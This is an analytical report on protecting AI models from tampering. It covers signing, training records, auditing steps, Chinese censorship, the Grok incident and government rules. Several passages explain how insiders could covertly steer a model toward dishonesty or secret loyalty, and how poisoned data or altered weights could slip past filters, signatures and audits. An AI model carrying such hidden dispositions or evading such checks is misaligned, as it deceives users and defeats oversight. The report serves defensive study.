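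Developers already use signing. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer worked together on the software, and *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its first full version in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, has adopted the standard. In November 2025, OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced practical guidance from the coalition.

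A model's signature offers protection only if someone checks it, and checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that producers sign their models, but operators who download a model to serve it to users still have to set up the check by hand. Red Hat ships a tool that can verify a model automatically before it starts, so the remaining problem is mostly getting operators to use such tools.

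### What a valid signature doesn't show

In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The model otherwise behaved much as before. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and called the demonstration PoisonGPT. The edit changed one fact rather than the model's character, but a user who overlooked the missing letter could have downloaded a more seriously corrupted model in the same way.

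Signing would have helped only users who knew whose signature to expect. Mithril could have signed the altered model under the misspelled name, and the signature would have been valid because nobody changed the files afterward. Sigstore's verification command therefore requires the user to state the expected signer. Similarly, a signature on one of the thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face could show who uploaded it, but not whether that person also made it less honest.

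People who run models on their own computers often use quantized copies, in which somebody has rounded the weights to save memory, for instance from 0.8137 to 0.81. A quantized file has a different hash from the original, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the "verifiability gap". A user could check a copy by quantizing the signed original and comparing the two, but this requires an exactly repeatable procedure, and the user could simply run the version they made.

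The main limit of a signature against tampering before release is that it can reveal only changes made after signing. If an insider weakens a model's honesty and the company then signs it, every check will confirm that users have received the model the insider produced. Repairing the model would invalidate the signature. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) makes a similar point about its own prototype, which can link a deployed model to a verified file but can't show which data or training steps caused the model's behavior.

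Signing also doesn't cover what the servers do with the weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the approved one, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. This would detect swapped weights but presumably not run-time steering, because a server can load the approved weights and then add a persona vector to the activations. To rule that out, a company would also have to verify its serving software.

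### Records of the training data

During training, the weights change at every step, so the developer has no fixed hash to compare them with and must protect what goes into training instead. For data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend using storage that nobody can overwrite and requiring several people to approve any change. They also recommend logging every filter and edit, the source of each document, and which model wrote each piece of synthetic text. To check that nobody has sabotaged the filters, they suggest occasionally planting known bad examples.

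The developer could also enter the hashes of its datasets in a transparency log before training starts, as *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* suggests. Nobody could then substitute a cleaner dataset and claim that the model had trained on it.

Records make it possible to search the data, but even a very accurate filter misses some poison. Researchers at Anthropic planted simple backdoors in models with up to 13 billion weights using only 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches a share c of the poisoned text, an attacker who needs n tokens to get through has to plant

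n / (1 − c)

With a filter that catches 99.9 percent, that comes to 287 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this would be only about 0.0003 percent of the training text of a very large model. They also assume that the filter never discards good text by mistake, although real filters do.

A character trait may take more data to instil than a simple trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyal model has to learn who its principal is, what the principal wants and how to help in unfamiliar situations, which would give a filter more chances to catch the tampering. The post leaves this to be tested and describes an experiment that points the other way. In Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues told a model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to general questions. They removed every open reference to the country and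 fine-tuned other models, including GPT-4.1, on what was left. Those models became pro-British too. A judge model that knew exactly how the attack worked still couldn't pick out the bad examples, and rewording every example didn't stop the effect.

The post notes that naming Britain as a favourite country is very different from scheming on its behalf. But flattery and false certainty are also simple tendencies, so Phantom Transfer may be more relevant to a general loss of honesty than to a sophisticated loyalty. A record of where the text came from would still be useful in such a case, because reviewers who found nothing wrong with the answers could see that a model with an unexplained prompt had written them.

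### Why the records must also cover code and settings

Unlike an inoculation prompt, a persona vector leaves no trace in the training data. To use one during training, somebody has to add code that changes the activations, a file containing the vector, and settings for its strength and the layer where it acts.

The record would therefore need to include the training code, the settings and every extra file that the software loads, such as a vector or an adapter. For reinforcement learning, it would also need the tasks and the rules for scoring answers. This is an inference from how preventative steering works, not a test result. Plan A as Davidson describes it tracks data but doesn't mention code, so it would leave this gap open.

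Banerjee and Aarne propose, for other reasons, a method that comes close to closing this gap. At each training step, a developer might save the weights before and after, the gradients, the settings, the random seeds and the batch of data. An investigator could then check whether the recorded data and settings account for the recorded change in the weights.

The drawback is the amount of storage. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and saving it at each of 10,000 steps would take 140 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights would need 20,000 terabytes, not counting the gradients. Banerjee and Aarne say that nobody has a scalable solution yet, and that many of the controls they recommend would slow developers down enough to discourage them from adopting any of them.

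Current standards cover only part of what such a record would need. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for listing software components, can describe a model's origins. But according to Sharif, who has submitted a draft on the subject to the Internet Engineering Task Force, neither provides cryptographic proof that the description is true. The OMS format can hold extra information, and Maruseac and colleagues planned to add the sources of training data and the hardware used.

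Sharif proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to the model's answers. Each record contains the hash of the one before it:

record k = signed (description of stage k, H(record k − 1))

If somebody edits the record for fine-tuning, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in the record for the next stage. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. It would show only that nobody had changed the records since they were made. An insider who steered the training run could describe it as ordinary fine-tuning and sign that description.

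### Repeating parts of a training run

An auditor can test whether a record is true by repeating some of the steps it describes. In simplified form, training changes a weight w as follows:

new w = w − (step size × gradient)

Suppose a weight is 2, the step size is 0.1, and the declared code and data give a gradient of −3. The new weight should be 2.3. If somebody applied a persona vector that changed the gradient to 1, the recorded weight will be 1.9 instead, and the auditor will know that something other than the declared code produced it.

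The auditor can repeat a random sample of training steps instead of the whole run. The chance that the sample includes an altered step follows the same formula as a tester's chance of seeing rare misbehaviour. If an insider steered a tenth of the steps, 50 random checks would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one of them, but that chance falls to 0.5 percent if the insider altered only one step in 10,000. Random checks are much better suited to detecting preventative steering, which acts throughout a stage of training, than a single poisoned batch.

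In practice, repeating a training step doesn't give exactly the same numbers, because of small variations in how chips carry out the arithmetic. The auditor has to allow some difference, and a weak intervention might fall within it. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne consider exactly repeatable training a promising research subject.

Several groups are developing practical ways to verify how a model was trained. *PoTS* (2025) describes how an independent auditor can confirm, during training, that a developer is using the declared data, architecture and settings. The method substantially reduced the success of backdoor attacks, even when up to 10 percent of the training data contained triggers. *Training Witnesses* (2026) combines random checks with a compact record of the data, and can also provide evidence that a developer did not use certain data. It reports that methods based on complete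 cryptographic proofs still require a lot of computation and that some work only for tiny models. Neither method was designed to detect persona vectors, so it is unclear how well either would do so.

Repeating a step also can't reveal tampering that is part of the declared procedure. If an insider gets the steering code into the company's official software, the auditor will run the same code and get the same weights. Somebody then has to read the code and work out what the vector is for. A vector isn't suspicious by itself, since developers have good reasons to steer toward a bad trait during training. Its numbers also don't reveal which trait it represents.

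A company could deal with this by requiring every vector to come with the examples that produced it. A second person could read the examples, recompute the vector and steer a test model with it to see how the model's behavior changes. This would take little effort and would also catch honest mistakes, such as a misplaced minus sign. Nobody seems to have made this a standard requirement, but it follows the same principle as the other checks.

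### Banerjee's case that defenders have the advantage

Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, is fairly optimistic about defenders' chances against attackers. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post from May 2026, he argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. He gives five reasons, each of which depends on a person being behind the attack.

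Defenders can copy the attacker's method, train a model with it and study the traces it leaves, whereas nobody has a recipe for accidental misalignment. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, saying only that a method of instilling a loyalty might also provide a way to detect it. He also expects attackers to rely on AI systems for the difficult technical work. An attacker would have to tell the AI what to do in plain language, so a company could monitor its employees' requests, which is easier than monitoring what a very capable AI does.

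A single attacker is also unlikely to corrupt the models of every company. A government could give the same task to models from three developers and investigate if one disagrees with the others. Catching an attacker has lasting value because the company can dismiss that person and retrain the model, whereas accidental misalignment may return after retraining.

Finally, there are a limited number of people and states that anyone would make a model loyal to. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if he includes every insider with access to the training systems. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* also describes the list as finite but says each test would take substantial resources, because an auditor has to distinguish real favouritism from ordinary variation in a model's answers.

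Banerjee's conclusion covers only the comparison with accidental misalignment. He isn't confident that the leading companies have the monitoring and logging his argument requires. He wants them to make tampering difficult enough, and the punishment severe enough, that a rational attacker wouldn't try, though he doesn't expect them to make it impossible.

### An insider who controls the training process

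Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states. He expects several states to have people inside the leading companies by the time AI systems can do AI research. Some of his five advantages are weakest against company leaders, who can override security controls.

Monitoring employees' conversations with AI systems wouldn't stop somebody who can switch the monitoring off. It might not stop an ordinary engineer who only wanted to make a model less honest, either. Banerjee assumes that instilling a sophisticated loyalty is too difficult for one researcher without AI assistance, but preventative steering is a published technique that a competent engineer could probably apply without asking an AI for help.

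The short list of principals doesn't help against a general loss of honesty, because such a model has no principal. Copying the attacker's method is more promising. A company could train two copies of a small model, one with an honesty vector and one without, and look for differences that would reveal the method. Because it would know how each copy was trained, it could measure its chances of detecting this kind of tampering before it had to detect a real case.

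Comparison with other companies' models is the most robust safeguard, since an executive doesn't control what competitors build. It would expose a model that lies about facts the others agree on. It would be less useful against flattery, which could easily affect all the models. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will eventually get so far ahead that no comparable model exists.

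Timing an attack is difficult for insiders of any rank. Later training can remove a disposition that an insider has instilled, so Banerjee thinks an attack is most likely to succeed at the end of training. But companies keep training their models after release, so the end is hard to identify. An insider might have to tamper again with each update, which would give others more chances to notice.

Requiring several people's approval is probably the most useful protection against one engineer acting alone. Banerjee and Aarne propose that no model should go into use until more than one person has authorised it and someone independent has confirmed that the deployed weights match the approved ones. The log would record who approved the release, what tests were done and how the model was intended to behave. If the same rule covered training code and settings, an engineer who wanted to add a vector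 would need a colleague to approve the change, either knowingly or through carelessness.

An executive could overrule the reviewers or choose ones who won't object. The executive may also control the company's own records, which limits their value. Hashes of the data, code and settings in an outside transparency log would be harder to remove. The executive could still decide what to log, and might log a false description from the start, but couldn't replace it later when an investigator asked for the original files.

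## Whether safeguards work when the developer or a government chooses the disposition

Signing, access controls and training records protect a model from people who act against its developer's wishes. They help much less if the developer wants the model to mislead its users, or a government requires this. Such a change may not count as tampering, because every developer shapes its models' character. The methods a company uses to train a chatbot to be polite, or to stay neutral about elections, are the same ones it would use to make the chatbot flatter the company's owner.

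Three criteria might separate tampering from legitimate design: authorisation (whether someone entitled to approve the change did so), disclosure (whether users can find out about it) and harm (whether it makes users' beliefs less accurate or works against their interests). The same change often counts as tampering under one criterion and as legitimate under another.

### Grok and unauthorised changes

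On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. The behaviour lasted a few hours.

xAI explained that somebody had changed the prompt of the bot that replies on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new text directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company called this an "unauthorized modification" that broke its policies and values. According to the statement, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes, whoever did it had circumvented the usual review of prompt changes. xAI promised more checks, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white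 genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) adds that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, and that Grok's system prompts later appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

If xAI's account is right, judging the change by whether it was authorised gives the correct result here, because an employee broke the rules. A stricter requirement for a second person's approval might have prevented it. But if the head of the company had approved the same prompt, the change would have been authorised and users would have read the same answers. Outsiders also had to rely on xAI's own account of who had approved what, and any company embarrassed by a change has a reason to call it unauthorised.

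Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's views, which people noticed two months later, fits this criterion even less well. By xAI's account, nobody had approved the habit, but it didn't come from anyone breaking a rule. The definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* covers any undisclosed service to a particular person, so even an accidental habit could count as a secret loyalty.

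### Political censorship in Chinese models

Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on AI-generated content. The resulting censorship is authorised, and it isn't entirely secret because the rules are public, but it still makes users' beliefs less accurate.

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effect by comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of them, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with misleading party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones.

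Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these percentages can't be compared directly with those for DeepSeek V3.1.

Language made almost no difference in another test. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a test of DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The chatbots refused or gave the official line in English, French and Japanese much as they did in Mandarin. This result could differ from CAISI's because the models and questions were different, or because of any filters the companies apply to their own chatbots.

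The effects also extend beyond questions about China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), describes how models answered questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Sometimes the answer dropped the other country altogether. Even if China's content rules are public, a user who asks about the opposition in their own country has little reason to suspect that those rules affect the answer, so disclosure can protect people only if it reaches them while they are relying on the model.

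### Telling censorship from caution

All developers train their models to refuse some requests, so a refusal to answer a political request could be ordinary caution. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from the request and asking again. If the model refuses less often, the political content probably caused some of the refusals.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets out a more formal comparison. It uses 58 pairs of harmful requests, one political and one not, chosen so that the two groups are about equally severe. Four Chinese and four American models receive them all in English, and the researchers fit

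refusal = α + β₁(CN × Political) + γCN + δPolitical + ε

where CN is 1 for a Chinese model and 0 for an American one, Political is 1 for a political request and 0 for any other, and ε is whatever the rest leaves unexplained. The coefficient γ measures how much more often Chinese models refuse in general, and β₁ measures the extra gap on political requests. Suppose that Chinese models refused 60 percent of the political requests and 40 percent of the others, and American models refused 20 and 30 percent. The gap would be 40 points on political requests and 10 on the others, so β₁ would be 30 points.

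With only eight models, the result could be a coincidence. The researchers relabel the models in every way that counts four as Chinese and see how often the relabelled data give a β₁ at least as large. There are 70 ways to do this, so even the clearest possible result would have a 1 in 70 chance, or about 1.4 percent, of arising from random labels.

These methods measure refusals, but false answers are more misleading because users who get a refusal at least know they haven't received an answer. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A user who believed this false claim would have no reason to look further.

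### Whether users can remove the censorship

Running a Chinese model on one's own computers keeps data out of China but doesn't remove the censorship. Just Security points out that a locally hosted model still repeats CCP talking points because training put them in its weights.

Further training might remove a disposition that a developer or government chose. Albergotti reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation. CTGT had expected some of the censorship to carry over through subliminal learning. It tested both models on 152 pairs of similar prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China, and used AI models from four American companies as judges. The censorship didn't carry over, and the new model said that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The study covered only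 one pair of models and doesn't explain why the censorship disappeared. In Phantom Transfer, by contrast, a fondness for Britain survived heavy filtering, so distillation isn't a dependable way to remove a disposition.

### Influence that no developer chose

A government can also affect models it does not control. Waight (2026) distinguishes direct control, as when a state regulates a developer or a company changes its own chatbot, from influence through training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that this research found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and can influence what models say about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

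This slant could arise without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic approving it or knowing about it. China's government may not have been targeting chatbots either, since it controls the media mainly to influence people. Authorisation and disclosure by the developer don't address such a case, even though users end up with less accurate beliefs. Comparing models from different companies, one of the better safeguards against a dishonest executive, would also work poorly if the models had all learned the same slant. Asking one model the same question in two languages would be more likely to expose the slant.

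### Harm to users as a criterion

The table applies the three criteria to some of these cases and to two invented ones.

| Case | Approved by someone entitled to? | Can users find out? | Less accurate beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt in May 2025 | No, according to xAI | Not at first | Yes |
| Grok 4 consulting Musk's views | No, according to xAI | By noticing the behaviour | Possibly |
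| Censorship in a Chinese model | Yes | The rules are public, but an answer may not mention them | Yes |
| A homework tutor that openly declines to write essays | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model that an executive secretly has trained to be less honest | Yes | No | Yes |

A good test for whether an approved change is tampering is whether it would lead users to believe something false or act against their interests, and whether they would rely on the model less if they knew about it. Harm matters most to users, but it can't be the only criterion because models also mislead people by mistake. False statements aren't enough either, since a model that plays a liar in a game deceives no one. The executive's secret training counts as tampering under this test, but the homework tutor doesn't. Censorship that users don't know about also counts, even if the law in the developer's country requires it.

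Somebody has to decide what is true or fair. This is easy enough for claims about detention camps, where there is evidence to check, but much harder for views on abortion or taxation. Banerjee and Aarne warn that government assessments of bias can easily become political themselves.

### The US rules on "truth-seeking" models

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favour of dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The truth-seeking principle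 thus relies on harm to users' beliefs, while the neutrality principle relies largely on disclosure. A vendor can meet the disclosure requirement by publishing documents such as the system prompt.

Supporters see the order as protecting honesty. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that it protects Americans from answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Those pictures were inaccurate, and Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after similar complaints. Read literally, the order's truth-seeking principle would also prohibit false certainty, whichever side it favoured. The order applies only to what the government buys, so private customers can still choose other models.

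Critics have good reason to suspect that the order imposes a viewpoint. Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) is the only dogma it names, and its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of research as well as political dispute. A model that summarised the research accurately could seem to violate the order. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. If an agency cancels a contract because a model violates the order's principles, the vendor has to pay for the model's removal, so a cautious company might adjust its model's answers to please officials before anybody complains.

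The instructions that followed in December 2025 are milder. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) restates both principles without the reference to DEI. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every vendor to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. On paper, the rules now seem to demand documents more than particular opinions, but officials still decide which answers count as biased and can end a contract over them.

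These documents would probably not reveal a disposition that a vendor wanted to hide. Hickok (2026) criticises the rules for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency may ask for more information, including what a developer did in training that would affect factual accuracy. An honest answer would have to mention a persona vector for honesty. Lying would carry some risk, because OMB tells agencies to make these requirements a condition of payment. But OMB also tells agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable, and without them an agency would struggle to check the answer.

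One of the optional questions covers changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government. Under it, a vendor would have to report Chinese censorship but not a change that the federal government had required. The rules don't bind national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply them there. They expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

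### Who would check for a government's own influence

Banerjee and Aarne wrote *AI Integrity* partly because government now relies heavily on AI models. They report that 64 percent of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A subverted model could give policymakers slanted briefings or lead intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary.

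Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing developers' systems, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and using what they call AI control. This means monitoring a model's actions in use and blocking harmful ones, since nobody may ever be certain the model is sound. They also want the US government to help. Intelligence agencies would test developers' security while private firms try to poison the developers' models, and the standards institute NIST would write voluntary security frameworks. The Department of Homeland Security would run a centre for sharing threat information, and research agencies such as DARPA would fund better ways to detect subversion.

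All the government bodies on that list belong to the executive branch. Dillingham and colleagues, discussing the report for the Foundation for American Innovation, see a conflict of interest in this. The executive branch has good reason to check models for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but much less reason to check for loyalty to a president or a senior official. It can also put pressure on developers. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. A company hoping for faster approval or a better contract might bias its model without being asked.

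Dillingham and colleagues point out that earlier administrations also pressured technology companies. The Biden White House pressed social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court ruled that this was unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

CAISI's recent history gives some support to the concern about relying on the executive. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the CCP, wrote that one head of CAISI lost the post after four days in April and the next resigned in July after three months. He also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan required it to evaluate this. Khanna belongs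 to the opposing party and relied partly on press reports, but CAISI's publications are consistent with the claim about censorship results. CAISI listed five fields in which it had tested DeepSeek V4, including cyber skills and mathematics, but none was political. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers that Chinese model's abilities, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship.

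Nothing here suggests that anyone has put a hidden loyalty into an American model. But if a government can stop its evaluator from publishing findings about a rival country's models, it could presumably also stop findings about itself. CAISI's earlier tests couldn't have detected a slant toward Washington, because they counted only the CCP's talking points.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, with legal authority to test models used in government and publish its findings where possible. Until then, they suggest that independent researchers test the commercial models that many officials already use. They also think audits would help developers, since a company under pressure to add a secret loyalty could reply that auditors would find it. This argument is sensible, but it depends on auditors being likely to find the loyalty, and auditors who can only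 question a model often miss narrow ones.

### Published descriptions of a model's intended character

Some developers publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that describe how their models should behave. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to deal with any loyalty disclosed in such a document.

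A developer that wants to hide a disposition can leave it out of the published description, so the description alone can't expose it. But specific promises in the description give testers something to check. If the developer promises that the model won't flatter users, and testers find that it praises bad business plans far more often than its predecessor did, the developer has to explain the difference. A vague promise that the model will be helpful and fair is much harder to test.

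Publishing the system prompt, as happened with Grok, helps less. It exposes a slanted instruction if the published prompt is the one in use. It doesn't show how training changed the weights, or whether the server adds a vector to the activations.

### Independent audits

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers starting in 2028. Whether an audit would catch a disposition that the developer wanted depends mostly on what the auditor examines. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its own written procedures would find nothing wrong with a change that the chief executive approved through those procedures.

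An auditor who chose the tests and could examine the weights, training code and data would be much more likely to find a deliberately trained disposition, but might still miss a narrow loyalty. The auditor's independence also matters, because a firm that the developer selects and pays has a reason to avoid awkward questions about the people in charge.

Annual audits also leave gaps. If a company released a new model every two months and the auditor examined only the current one, five of the six released each year would go uninspected. An executive could also wait until the audit was over before ordering a change to a model's disposition. Requiring the company to preserve all its models and training records would let an auditor inspect the models it had missed.

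### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company could see a model before release and perhaps watch its training, which an evaluator who visits once a year cannot do.

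This check is the most likely to catch deliberate steering, if the evaluators have enough access. A company can hardly hide a large training run from people in the building, but preventative steering adds only some code and a small file to a run they already know about. Evaluators would need to read the training code and settings, and to check any vector they found against the examples that produced it.

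Investigators would need access to more than the finished model, or they would have little advantage over other auditors. They would also need the right to publish their findings and protection from removal by the executives they were investigating. A voluntary pledge can't guarantee any of this, because the company that made it can change the terms.

### The European Union's rules on poisoning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against data poisoning, where an attacker manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, where an attacker manipulates a pre-trained component. High-risk systems include some that employers use to select staff and some that authorities use to decide on benefits.

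The article treats poisoning as an attack and refers to "unauthorised third parties". It should lead developers to check their suppliers' data and any model they build on, which would help against outsiders. But it wouldn't catch a disposition the developer chose, because a developer isn't an unauthorised third party to its own model.

Article 5 comes closer, because it applies to the developer's own intentions. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that its maker had trained to deceive people into ruinous investments might fall under this ban. Slight flattery or a small political slant probably wouldn't, because no single user would suffer significant harm, even if the effect across millions of users were large. A regulator would also first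 have to discover the disposition by some other means. Neither article applies to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the Act excludes them.
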